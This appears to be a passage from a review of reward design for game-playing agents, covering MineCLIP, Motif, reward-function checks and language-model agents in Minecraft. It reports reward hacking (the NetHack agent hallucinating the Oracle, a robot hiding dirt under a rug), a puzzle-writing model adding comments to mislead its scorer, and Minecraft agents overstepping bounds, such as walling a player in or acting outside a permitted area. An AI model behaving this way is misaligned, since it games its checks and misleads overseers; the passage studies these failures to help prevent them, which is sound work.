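The model's training data consisted of 640,000 video clips, each 16 seconds long and paired with a transcript of what the player was saying. Training raised the score for a clip and its own transcript and lowered the score for mismatched pairs. Players often describe what they are doing, so nobody had to label the clips by hand.

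Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on 12 tasks. The first eight have a definite test for success in the game's data, and the agent also earned a reward for passing it. The last four, which the researchers call creative tasks, have no such test, so MineCLIP was the only source of reward. The table gives average success rates over three training runs:

| Task | MineCLIP | MineCLIP, ignoring frame order | Hand-written reward | Reward for success only |
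|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 6.5% | 62.8% | 0% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0% | 48.3% | 0.3% |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.6% | 52.3% | 0% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0% | 41.9% | 0.3% |
| Fight a spider | 80.5% | 60.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3% | 72.3% | 49.8% | 8.8% |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6% | 0% | 13.6% | 0% |
| Fight an enderman | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Find a Nether portal | 37.4% | 89.8% | – | – |
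| Find an ocean | 33.4% | 54.3% | – | – |
| Dig a hole | 91.6% | 88.1% | – | – |
| Lay a carpet | 97.6% | 98.8% | – | – |

Over the first eight tasks, the standard version of MineCLIP averaged 37%, compared with 45% for hand-written rewards and 7% for rewarding success alone. Fan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MineCLIP and the hand-written rewards. But with only eight tasks and results that varied widely between runs (the standard deviation for milking a cow was 37 percentage points), the test could easily have missed a real difference. Even so, MineCLIP came fairly close to the hand-written rewards without anyone writing a separate reward for each task.

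Agents rewarded by the original CLIP, which had not been trained on Minecraft videos, never succeeded at any of the first eight tasks. The researchers suspect that Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones. A scoring model therefore needs to be trained on the game it scores.

The high success rates on the creative tasks should be read with some caution, because the standard version of MineCLIP was also used to classify those attempts as successes or failures. Its classifications closely matched human labels on a set of 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task, with F1 scores (a measure that penalizes both false alarms and misses) of 97 to 100 out of 100. MineCLIP can therefore sort ordinary attempts, but an agent trained to raise its MineCLIP score may find unusual behaviour that is wrongly classified as success. A designer should also have people judge some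 of the fully trained agent's attempts.

MineCLIP also gives little guidance when different situations look alike. Li and colleagues found that its rewards for different underground scenes were too similar to be useful, and it raised the success rate on their diamond task only from 38.9% to 40.5%. It worked much better for trees because its score rose when a tree came into view.

Because the score depends on what is on the screen, an agent rewarded with the raw score at every step may get more reward by standing in front of a sheep with shears than by finishing the job. Using the score as a potential would remove this incentive. Sixteen frames are also too few to judge a long project such as a village house, though a designer could use the model to check a particular view of the finished building.

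### Turning a language model's preferences into a reward

A language model can score events in a game without seeing the screen if the game describes them in words. NetHack shows a text message on about 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used these messages to create a reward in three stages:

1. They collected messages from agents of varying skill and formed 500,000 pairs. The language model Llama 2 chose the message in each pair that suggested better play, or neither.
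2. They trained a small reward model to predict these choices, with the same formula that researchers use for human comparisons.
3. They trained an agent on the reward model's scores, sometimes together with a reward from the game.

Llama 2 is far too slow to run at every step of training, so this method uses it to label the pairs once, and the small model then provides the rewards during training.

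The program adjusts the reward model's score for each message m before paying it:

r = score(m)/N(m)³

The program divides the reward for a message by N(m)³, where N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. A message worth 1 point the first time is worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. Even if it appeared forever, the total would be only about 1.2 points, so the agent gains little by repeating an event. The program also gives no reward for messages that score in the lower half, where the language model's preferences are less reliable.

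The division matters because Llama 2 favoured messages about useful objects such as armour and weapons. When Klissarov and colleagues left it out, agents got stuck in endless loops, trying to use objects that their controls did not let them use. Llama 2 also tended to favour longer messages, though length has nothing to do with good play.

The agent trained on Motif's reward alone got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent hurried down into the dungeon, where it met monsters it was too weak to fight. Motif's agent killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Training on both rewards gave the highest scores.

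The agents also treated their pets differently. Each player starts with a pet and earns points for killing it. The score-trained agent killed its pet in 99.4% of episodes, compared with 33.4% for the agent trained on Motif's reward alone. Nobody had written a rule about pets, but messages about hurting them were among those that received the lowest rewards.

The designer can change the agent's behaviour by changing the instructions to the language model. Instructions to prefer gold led the agent to collect 106% more gold, and instructions to prefer combat led to 150% more kills. As a side effect, the combat instructions also made the reward model reward attacking the pet.

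### The agent that hallucinated its goal

Klissarov and colleagues also tested their method on a task with a very sparse reward. The agent earned a reward of 50 for standing next to the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. No earlier agent had made meaningful progress on this task without learning from human play. Klissarov and colleagues report that an agent trained on this reward and Motif's together succeeded about 30% of the time, while Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%.

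When the researchers watched it play, however, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a type of monster.
2. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate.
3. While the agent hallucinated, the game showed monsters as randomly chosen characters. The agent stayed close to one without attacking, even though the monster might attack it.
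4. If the monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program registered a success and paid the reward.

The program checked which character appeared beside the agent on the screen, rather than which one was actually there. The detection rule worked in ordinary play but failed in an unusual case, as with VPT's phantom crafting table.

An agent trained only on the Oracle reward did not find this trick. It would have had to survive, kill the right monster, eat it and then avoid attacking another one before earning any reward. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers suspected Motif's reward made the agent explore better and so reach rarer parts of the game.

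The messages that Motif rewarded suggest how this could have happened. Messages about killing monsters scored highly, as did messages offering the agent a corpse to eat, so an agent trained on these rewards would probably eat a yellow mold eventually. Once it had hallucinated the Oracle by luck, the reward of 50 would make it more likely to repeat those actions.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour by itself and the problem appeared when they combined the two. But the Oracle reward was already faulty, and earlier agents were too weak to exploit it. Designers should therefore retest a reward function when they reuse it with a more capable agent, even if it has worked well for years.

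Rewording the instructions to Llama 2 while keeping nearly the same meaning produced an agent that went down into the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The rewording made no significant difference when the goal was a high game score. Small changes in wording can evidently determine whether an agent finds a loophole, but a designer can't predict which wording will be safe. Correcting the test for success is more dependable. When the researchers counted a success only if the agent was not hallucinating, the agent still found the Oracle, though less often.

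A better language model might not have prevented the problem. Larger versions of Llama 2 led to higher success rates on another task, reaching the third level of the dungeon. The largest version also led to far more successes on the Oracle task, but if the agents in that comparison used the same trick, the better reward model only made them better at exploiting the check.

### Newer agents that learn from model-given scores

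Recent agents combine scores from general-purpose models with fixed checks. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent, built on the company's Gemini model, that plays many 3D games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. In its main stage of reinforcement learning, each task has a starting point, an instruction and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded, so this stage does not depend on scores from a model.

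Researchers seldom have access to the internal data of commercial games, so many of the programs that test SIMA 2 read text on the screen, such as a message that the player has picked up an item. Some of these tests require the text to stay visible for several seconds, because an agent can trigger a message by accident. In some tasks, the agent must also stop acting once it has finished, which shows whether it recognizes success.

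*SIMA 2* uses three models to learn in a new environment. One sets tasks, the second is the agent that attempts them, and the third scores the attempts. The agent can then learn new skills from its own scored experience, without a person writing a reward for each one. It has also done this in realistic worlds generated by Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model. These worlds have no ordinary game record of items or events, so a model that judges the video is a natural choice for scoring.

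Checking whether a scoring model is accurate still requires human judgments. The SIMA team asked people whether recorded attempts had succeeded and which of two attempts was better, partly to calibrate its reward models. Because people do not always agree, the team collected five ratings for each video when it used human judges to measure the agent's performance.

A scoring model can be misled by what another model writes about its own work. This happened outside games in ACES, a system described by Dharna and colleagues, in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another identified the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that described its simple puzzles as requiring advanced skills, which misled the second model. The researchers solved this by showing the second model only the code. SIMA 2 can tell its user when it has finished a task, so a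 designer training an agent like it should consider hiding such messages from the scoring model.

A program called Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and a second model scored how unsafe each answer was. The search found strange prompts that led the scoring model to label safe answers as unsafe, and these filled the program's collection with useless results. A model was harder to fool when it compared two answers than when it scored one. A designer could do the same with game agents by having the model compare each new attempt with an earlier one that a person has checked.

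## Testing a reward function for loopholes

A reward function can look sensible and still reward behaviour the designer doesn't want, whether a person or a language model wrote it. The designer can find some of these flaws with simple arithmetic before training starts. Others appear only once an agent is skilled enough to exploit them, so the designer has to keep checking during and after training.

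### Eight checks on an invented reward function

Suppose a designer wants a Minecraft agent to leave its base, mine ten pieces of iron ore, put them in a chest at the base, and still be alive after ten minutes. The first draft of the reward function is:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Putting a piece of iron ore in the chest | 5 |
| Picking up a piece of iron ore | 2 |
| Each block the agent descends | 0.1 |
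| Each health point lost | −0.5 |
| Death | −10 |

Knox and colleagues, whose review of self-driving research came up earlier, propose eight checks for reward functions. This one does badly:

| Check | What to look for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a method instead of an outcome | Fails: pays for descending and for picking up ore |
| Preference order | Runs that people would rank differently | Fails: a fatal trip beats staying at the base |
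| Indifference point | A risk that people would not accept | Fails: justifies trips that are usually fatal |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns more than good behaviour | Fails: pays for the same ore repeatedly |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but carry no reward | Warning: ignores damage to the base |
| Redundant attributes | Outcomes that count twice | Warning: fatal damage counts as damage and as death |
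| Trial and error | Amounts tuned until the agent learned well | No warning yet |
| Incomplete description | No stated discount factor, ending rule or step length | Warning: no discount factor |

A failure in the top four rows shows a flaw in the reward function, while a failure in the bottom four is only a reason to look more closely.

To check the preference order, the designer chooses runs that almost everyone would rank the same way and adds up their rewards. In a successful trip, the agent descends 40 blocks, loses 4 health points and stores all ten pieces. In a fatal one, it descends 40 blocks, picks up ten pieces and falls into lava with its full 20 health points. Most designers would rather the agent stayed at the base than made the fatal trip. The totals are:

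| Run | First draft | Without the two shaping rewards | Death penalty also raised to 422 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful trip | 72 | 48 | 48 |
| Staying at the base | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatal trip | 4 | −20 | −432 |
| Highest risk of death worth taking | Any | 71% | 10% |

In the first draft, the agent keeps 24 points for ore and depth when it dies, more than the 20 points it loses. Dropping those two rewards ranks the runs correctly. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this kind of comparison into a metric for how well a reward function matches a person's preferences, and warns that the metric can mislead if the stated preferences are inaccurate.

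The last row of the table is the indifference point, worked out here from whole runs. If S, B and F are the totals for success, staying at the base and a fatal trip, the agent should go out whenever its risk of dying is below:

(S − B)/(S − F)

With the second version, the break-even risk of death is 48/68, or 71%. To lower it to 10%, the designer needs a fatal trip to total −432 points. The damage term already subtracts 10, so the death penalty has to be 422.

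Such a large penalty could teach an untrained agent to stay at home. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves, or starting from a fairly good policy. The final reward function still reflects the risk the designer would accept.

To find loopholes, Knox and colleagues recommend comparing a run that contains the bad behaviour with the same run changed only enough to remove it. For example, an agent that has stored its ore could take a piece out of the chest and put it back once a second. Over five minutes, this would earn 1,500 points on top of the 48 for the trip. The designer could instead give points only when the chest holds more ore than at any earlier time in the episode.

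A short script can often reveal a loophole in a reward function before training begins. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, by scripting robots to hop while facing backwards or rock in place. These robots scored about as well on the walking and crawling tasks as trained robots that had earned at least 75% of the available reward.

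Knox and colleagues add up rewards without discounting because they treat discounting as an aid to learning, not part of the goal. But the agent trains on discounted rewards, so the discount factor can change which behavior it learns. Suppose it takes its 4 points of damage at step 2,000 and stores all the ore at step 9,000. With a discount factor of 0.999, the damage is worth −0.27 at the start and the ore only 0.006, so the agent should stay at home even if the trip is certain to succeed. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the same trip is worth 18.7. The designer should therefore calculate the total reward both with and without discounting.

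### What the checks found in 19 driving papers

Knox and colleagues examined 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the return for a car that stays parked and for one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes the higher return.

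They then calculated how rarely a car would have to crash for driving to earn more reward than staying parked. Under all nine reward functions, driving would earn more even if the car crashed more often than drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. Under the most cautious one, this would still be true at 2,000 times those drivers' crash rate. These estimates are rough, and one of the nine papers was about a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard, but the gap is far too large to be explained by imprecise estimates.

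As noted earlier, 13 of the 19 papers used shaping rewards. Eight of those 13 were among the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely, and none of the eight explicitly separated the shaping reward from the true reward. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, ending conditions and step length.

Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes, perhaps because researchers had already noticed such loopholes and adjusted the rewards. All eight teams that described their design process had worked by trial and error.

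### The trouble with tuning by trial and error

Trial and error can remove an obvious loophole, but it can also produce a reward function that works only with the algorithm and settings used to tune it. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a small grid game. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The goal is to be fed for as many steps as possible.

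A reward function for this game needs only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 such functions. They trained ten agents on each function under every setting, then ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed.

Changing the discount factor almost completely reshuffled the ranking. The rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, agents stayed fed for an average of about 94,000 of 400,000 training steps at 0.8, but about 13,000 at 0.99.

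The learning algorithm also affected the results. In a smaller comparison of 107 reward functions, one function led to about 232,000 fed steps with an algorithm called DDQN but only 107 with another called A2C. The difference shrank but remained large when the researchers repeated the test with 30 more agents for each algorithm.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, most of them PhD students, an hour to train the best agent they could. They found two problems:

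- 53% submitted a reward function whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the game. Most of the functions worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but many failed when they were in opposite corners.
- Of the 22 people whose results the researchers could test for overfitting, 15 had tried and rejected a function that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly easy test to fail, since a function had to be better with only one algorithm.

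Participants often went wrong by rating how good each situation was without considering how the rewards would add up. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, which seems reasonable because drinking brings the agent closer to eating. Under this reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. A Minecraft designer who rewards an agent for every step spent near a tree would make the same mistake.

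This was one simple game, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the practical advice is still sensible. Knox and colleagues say that a designer who watches an agent train should change the true reward only if they see that the reward measures the goal badly. Changes that merely help the agent learn belong in a separate shaping term. Before settling on a function, the designer should also try it with another discount factor or algorithm, and in several kinds of world.

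This test can miss flaws in the reward function if it uses only difficult worlds. In the driving experiments of *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a nearly empty road with two other cars exposed a flaw that made the self-driving car crash. Such situations had scored as easy on a simple measure of difficulty.

### NetHack agents that stayed near the entrance

During training, the designer needs a measure of the intended goal that is not used in the reward. The 2021 NetHack Challenge shows what can happen without one. The organizers ranked entries by the number of games won, then by median game score (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*). No agent came close to winning, so the ranking depended on the score.

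The score is a fair guide to how well people play. A winning player needs at least 12,200 points, and 20,000 winning games by people averaged 6.98 million. But the best entry's median score was only 5,300, and at that level an agent can raise its score without getting any closer to winning.

The game gave each agent a range of characters, some much weaker than others, and the median encouraged teams to raise their below-average scores. Some teams deliberately kept their agents on the top levels, where weak characters were safer from dangerous monsters. The team behind RAPH, which won the prize for agents that used neural networks, reported that most of the score comes from fighting. An agent could therefore do fairly well by staying near the entrance and killing whatever appeared. Staying there probably also contributed to many deaths from hunger, because an agent that doesn't explore runs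 out of food.

The top three entries were hand-written programs, so the problem was not limited to reinforcement learning. People competing for a high score also found ways to raise it without making progress in the game.

But staying near the entrance can also be good preparation. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024) explains that AutoAscend, the winning program, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, then descended rapidly. Testers can't distinguish this from camping by the score alone, but they can with a record of the deepest level reached over time.

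Hambro and colleagues suggested that future contests reward specific achievements. *BALROG* (2024) instead used records of human games to estimate the chance of winning after reaching each dungeon level and each experience level. Its measure of an agent's progress is the higher of the two estimates. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trained agents on the game score but reported their progress with this measure.

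BALROG's measure also has a weakness, because an agent can score well with either a high dungeon level or a high experience level. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes a game in which Claude Opus 5.5 dug down to dungeon level 11 while still at experience level 1, then died with a score of 576. A person who reaches dungeon level 11 has usually become strong on the way, so the measure would give this agent too much credit. In a later game, the same model survived a similar emergency and scored 25,822. Tracking dungeon level and experience level separately would show the difference.

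The same problem affects games without fighting. *TextQuests* (2025) found that an agent can often finish a classic text adventure without getting the maximum score, because the game's designers awarded points for exploration and cleverness. *TextQuests* therefore tracks checkpoints on the way to the ending.

For the iron-mining agent, the designer could record how much ore is in the chest at the end and whether the agent is alive. If the return keeps rising while these measures stay flat, the designer should watch recordings of the agent. The designer should also avoid using at least one such measure to choose which version of the agent to keep, since selecting on a measure may favor agents that exploit its flaws.

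### Watching recordings with the numbers on screen

Recordings of episodes reveal behaviour that nobody thought to measure. The designer should watch some chosen at random and some with unusually high returns, since a loophole the agent has just found may appear in only a few episodes at first.

Video can also hide important failures. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated how well robots had completed their tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's scores on a set of simple robot-arm tasks, but only 0.36 on tasks that involved helping a patient and 0.26 on HumanoidBench. One robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the task's reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, which is enough to cause severe pain but hard for a viewer to see.

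A Minecraft recording may not show that the agent is starving or that the ore in its hand came from its own chest. Displaying health, inventory, position and the latest reward beside the video would make these problems much easier to spot.

### Stronger agents and sudden failures

A reward function that passes these tests with a weak agent may not be safe for a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed reward functions, or proxies, for four simulations: traffic, the response to COVID, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured how well the agents did on the true reward.

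Larger networks did worse on the true reward with five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases the drop was sudden, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. The true goal was mainly to shorten everyone's journey, but the proxy reward was for a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which briefly slowed the other cars, while agents with larger networks stopped on the ramp and never merged. Stopping let the highway traffic move faster, but the average journey took longer because the stopped car never finished its own.

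A designer could not have predicted this from the smaller agents' results. The proxy usually had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even in agents that went on to exploit the difference, so in most cases it was not an obviously poor choice.

Longer training could have the same effect as a larger network. In a version of Riverraid where the proxy gave too little weight to flying smoothly, the true reward rose, then fell as training continued. In another version, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving without shooting. Agents with larger networks survived longer and also earned more of the true reward, which was the game's score, although some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

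Pan and colleagues chose the flaws themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often ordinary reward functions fail. But the results show that a designer should repeat the tests after enlarging the network, training for longer or giving the agent finer control. The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal also exploited a flaw, in the Oracle reward, that weaker agents had never reached.

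Automatic detectors were not reliable enough to replace these tests. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks.

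### Why almost every proxy is hackable

It would be better to prove that a reward function has no loopholes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what such a proof would have to show. A proxy is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy return never lowers the expected true return. It is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

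J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Here J is a policy's average return under each reward function.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the true reward. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom seems safe, because no set of clean rooms scores higher than another on this proxy but lower on the true reward.

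This is no longer true if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic and kitchen on nine days out of ten and does nothing on the tenth:

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic and kitchen on 90% of days | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Clean only the attic every day | 1 | 1 |

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same return. Limiting the agent to policies that are close to the best, or only slightly random, does not remove the problem. Useful unhackable proxies always exist when the agent chooses from a fixed, finite list of policies,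 but this guarantee does not cover most game-playing agents, because training can continuously adjust the probabilities with which they choose actions.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if its only flaw is that it undervalues an excellent policy the agent would never find. A hackable proxy may also cause no trouble in practice. The result is therefore a reason to keep testing, not evidence that every Minecraft agent will exploit its reward function. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking means restricting the agent's policies or limiting how far it optimizes the proxy.

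### Three ways to close a loophole

When the designer finds a loophole, they can change the reward, change the game or restrict the agent. For the agent that keeps moving ore in and out of the chest, they could reward only new ore, replace the chest with a container that doesn't open, or block the agent from taking ore out. Changing the reward is probably best here, because the agent may later need the ore to make tools.

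A reward function is easy to change, but the amounts have to be right. Pan and colleagues mention a hide-and-seek game with movable boxes and ramps, in which the hiders learned to run away from the seekers endlessly if there was no penalty for leaving the play area. Suppose a hider earns 1 point for every step it avoids the seekers and has 200 steps left. Running away would still be worthwhile with a single penalty of 50 for leaving, but not with a penalty of 2 for each step outside.

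Changing the game to remove a loophole avoids having to calculate how large a penalty must be. For example, when StarCraft II agents crossed a boundary to get the built-in player's help, the researchers changed the boundary, so they didn't need a penalty large enough to outweigh that help. But a designer can't always change the game, and an agent trained in a repaired version may still find the old loophole if people use that agent in the original game.

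A learned simulator is harder to repair because it may have many unknown errors. In the learned version of Doom, for example, penalizing the movement that stopped the monsters from firing would have left any other errors in place. It is better to test the agent regularly in the real game. If it does much worse there, the designer can add recordings of its real play to the simulator's training data.

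*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) studies a robot on a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The true goal was to carry the dirt to the bin, but the proxy was a sensor's count of cells with no visible dirt, which the robot could also raise by covering dirt with a rug. Osei first tested two scripted policies on 20 layouts. The policy that hid the dirt got a sensor reading of 24.0 and the one that delivered it got 23.9, so the robot had no incentive to do the harder job of delivering it. Limits are useful when the designer can identify a forbidden action, such as hiding dirt, but doesn't want to choose a penalty for it.

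An agent trained on the sensor alone covered two patches and delivered none. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying some when the episode ended. This agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. Both agents ended with a sensor reading of 23.

Osei also proved that, in this game, the three totals always satisfy:

sensor gain = dirt delivered + violations

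A strict limit on violations would therefore guarantee a minimum amount of real cleaning. If the program allowed at most one violation and the sensor reading rose by three, the robot must have delivered at least two patches. But the experiment used a fixed penalty, so it did not test this guarantee. Osei reports that the equation held for both agents, with sensor gains of 2 and 3. These different gains seem inconsistent with the agents' identical final readings if both started from the same layout.

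The penalty was probably not enough by itself. The second agent also trained for longer and learned from recorded examples of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the experiment, newer data gradually overwrote these examples, and the agent's true performance fell towards that of the first agent. The test also used only one layout.

In the equation, subtracting the violations from the sensor gain gives exactly the amount of dirt delivered. A designer who can detect every violation can therefore calculate the true reward and use that instead. In a game like Minecraft, the designer usually knows only the violations they have already seen. Blocking those is still worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent won't find another loophole.

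### When an unexpected strategy is worth keeping

Not every surprise needs fixing. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played such an unusual move against the champion Lee Sedol that some expert players thought the person placing its stones had made a mistake. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, as saying that Go players learn to play this type of move on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth and won the game. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, rediscovered standard opening patterns that people had developed over centuries, then dropped some for new ones that top players now study.

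Penalizing the program for straying from human play might have prevented these discoveries. But Go is unusually safe for a creative agent because winning is both the reward and the goal, so a strange move that wins more games is a good one.

In an open-world game, the designer has to decide whether a strange strategy serves the goal. Küttler and colleagues describe a NetHack program called BotHack that created and killed large numbers of monsters called black puddings, which raised its level and produced useful items. The game's rules allowed this and it made the character stronger, so a designer who only wanted to win might have accepted the strategy. NetHack's developers evidently considered it an exploit and removed it from later versions.

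Measures left out of the reward can help here. If the iron-mining agent finds an odd route that brings home more ore with fewer deaths, the designer should probably leave it alone. If it gets the extra ore by tearing down a village, the designer has found something the goal left out and needs to add it to the reward function.

Loopholes are harder to identify when the only objection is that the behaviour looks wrong. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two people's ratings of whether a robot had completed its task had a correlation of 0.83, but their ratings of whether it had done so naturally had a correlation of only 0.54. A designer who wants a character to move or build like a person should therefore include that in the goal from the start and ask several people to judge it.

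## Giving goals in words to language-model agents

Some agents, like the Gemini agents that defeated the Ender Dragon, follow an instruction instead of optimizing a reward function. No program computes a reward during play and the model itself doesn't change, so it can't learn an exploit over thousands of episodes.

Like a reward function, an instruction leaves out most of what a person wants, so an agent can do what the instruction says without achieving its purpose. Most current language models have also been trained with reinforcement learning before they play the game, often on automatically scored mathematics and coding problems, and habits from that training may carry over. An instruction has no reward amounts to add up, so the designer can't check it with arithmetic and has to rely more on watching what the agent does.

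### Two stories from Minecraft servers

Two anecdotes illustrate how an agent can take an instruction too literally. In one, a player asks for wood, and the agent chops down the player's tree house because it is made of wood. In the other, a player asks for protection, and the agent walls the player in.

The second story comes first-hand from the X user @repligate, who described adding two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Opus, to a Minecraft server through Mindcraft, a program that connects language models to the game. Micael's forum thread *AI trying to play Minecraft* reproduces the post. When someone told Sonnet to protect @repligate, it wrote a routine to teleport to the player, look for threats and build a barrier of blocks around the player. @repligate took this for an attack and tried to run, but the barrier followed.

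Sonnet also collected gold very effectively when players asked for some, leaving holes in the landscape that @repligate often fell into. It always broke the windows to get in or out of the players' house instead of using the door. Opus played on the same server with the same software, but it often forgot to do anything in the game because it was busy role-playing in the chat.

The tree-house story is much weaker evidence because it circulates second-hand, with no named model, witness or log. It is best treated as an illustration. Even @repligate's account is one person's description of informal play with a 2024 model, and it does not record how often Sonnet responded sensibly.

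The software may explain some of this behaviour, because these agents can often act on things they cannot see. A model that calls a command to collect the nearest wood may get no information that the wood is part of a house. The broken windows could also have come from route-finding code that sets only a low penalty for breaking glass. If so, giving the agent better observations might help more than improving the wording of the instruction.

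Another reply is that models treat Minecraft as a game, where people play pranks and break things for fun. This is a good reason not to use behavior on a Minecraft server to predict what a model would do to a real house. It is less convincing as an excuse for an assistant, since a player who asks for help normally wants it. @repligate also describes Sonnet as earnest and single-minded, which doesn't suggest that it was playing a prank.

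A designer can guard against the tree-house problem by telling the agent to leave players' buildings alone. A program that rejects any command to break blocks in a protected area is more dependable, because it works even if the model misinterprets the instruction.

### An agent told to maximise diamonds

In a hackathon project he later described on LessWrong, Andrzejewski tested what happens when a model pursues one fixed objective for a long time. He told the model it was an all-powerful god named "Diamond Maximizer" whose sole purpose was to produce as many diamonds as possible within an area of 100 by 100 by 320 blocks.

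The model acted by writing Minecraft commands. The most useful was /fill, which fills a box with a chosen type of block, up to 32,768 at a time. Covering the whole area therefore takes about 100 commands even if every box is as large as possible. The program ran in a loop:

1. The model wrote one or more commands, and the program ran them in the game.
2. The program sent the model the word "Continue", along with the original instruction and the model's last ten actions.
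3. The model wrote its next commands.

In early tests, the model created diamonds in ways Andrzejewski had not planned for, such as summoning chests of them. Some of its commands affected places outside the area or crashed the game. Andrzejewski then told it to use only the /fill command.

After that, the model began well but gradually drifted from its goal. For the first five to ten actions, it placed only diamond blocks. At about action 14, it started placing diamond ore, and at action 22 it filled a space with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions, it built something like a castle of gold, glass and end stone, a pale block from the dragon's home. Andrzejewski saw the drift begin at roughly the same point in several trials.

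This is almost the reverse of specification gaming, because the agent did worse on the stated objective the longer it played. The first step is debatable, since diamond ore contains diamonds and the instruction encouraged creativity, but gold and glass clearly did not serve the goal.

Andrzejewski suggests that the model occasionally picked an unlikely word, such as "diamond_ore" instead of "diamond_block", and that these words then influenced its later choices because they appeared in the list of recent actions. The experiment did not test this explanation. Another possibility is that the model had too little information about what it had already filled and treated each "Continue" as a request for something new.

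Andrzejewski then added a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which periodically reviewed the agent's actions and reminded it of the goal if it had strayed from it. The second model kept no memory between reviews, so a long history could not mislead it too. The agent filled the area with diamond in all five attempts after this change, compared with none of five before it.

Such a clear difference is unlikely to be luck, even with so few attempts. But Andrzejewski compares "initial" with "final" simulations, and other parts of the setup may have changed between them. Andrzejewski also reports, inconsistently, that the checking model eliminated drift and that it struggled to recognise subtle drift. A designer could check the boundary more simply, with a program that compares a /fill command's coordinates with the permitted area before running the command.

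### Keeping a quantity in balance

Many useful goals in a game call for a certain amount of something rather than as much as possible. For example, a player might want an agent to keep about 100 loaves of bread in a chest. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested whether language models can hold a quantity near a target, using text simulations with no map or movement. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each in every simulation, with 100 steps per run.

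In the simplest balancing task, a quantity drifted randomly and the model chose how much to add at each step. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models mostly succeeded at this task.

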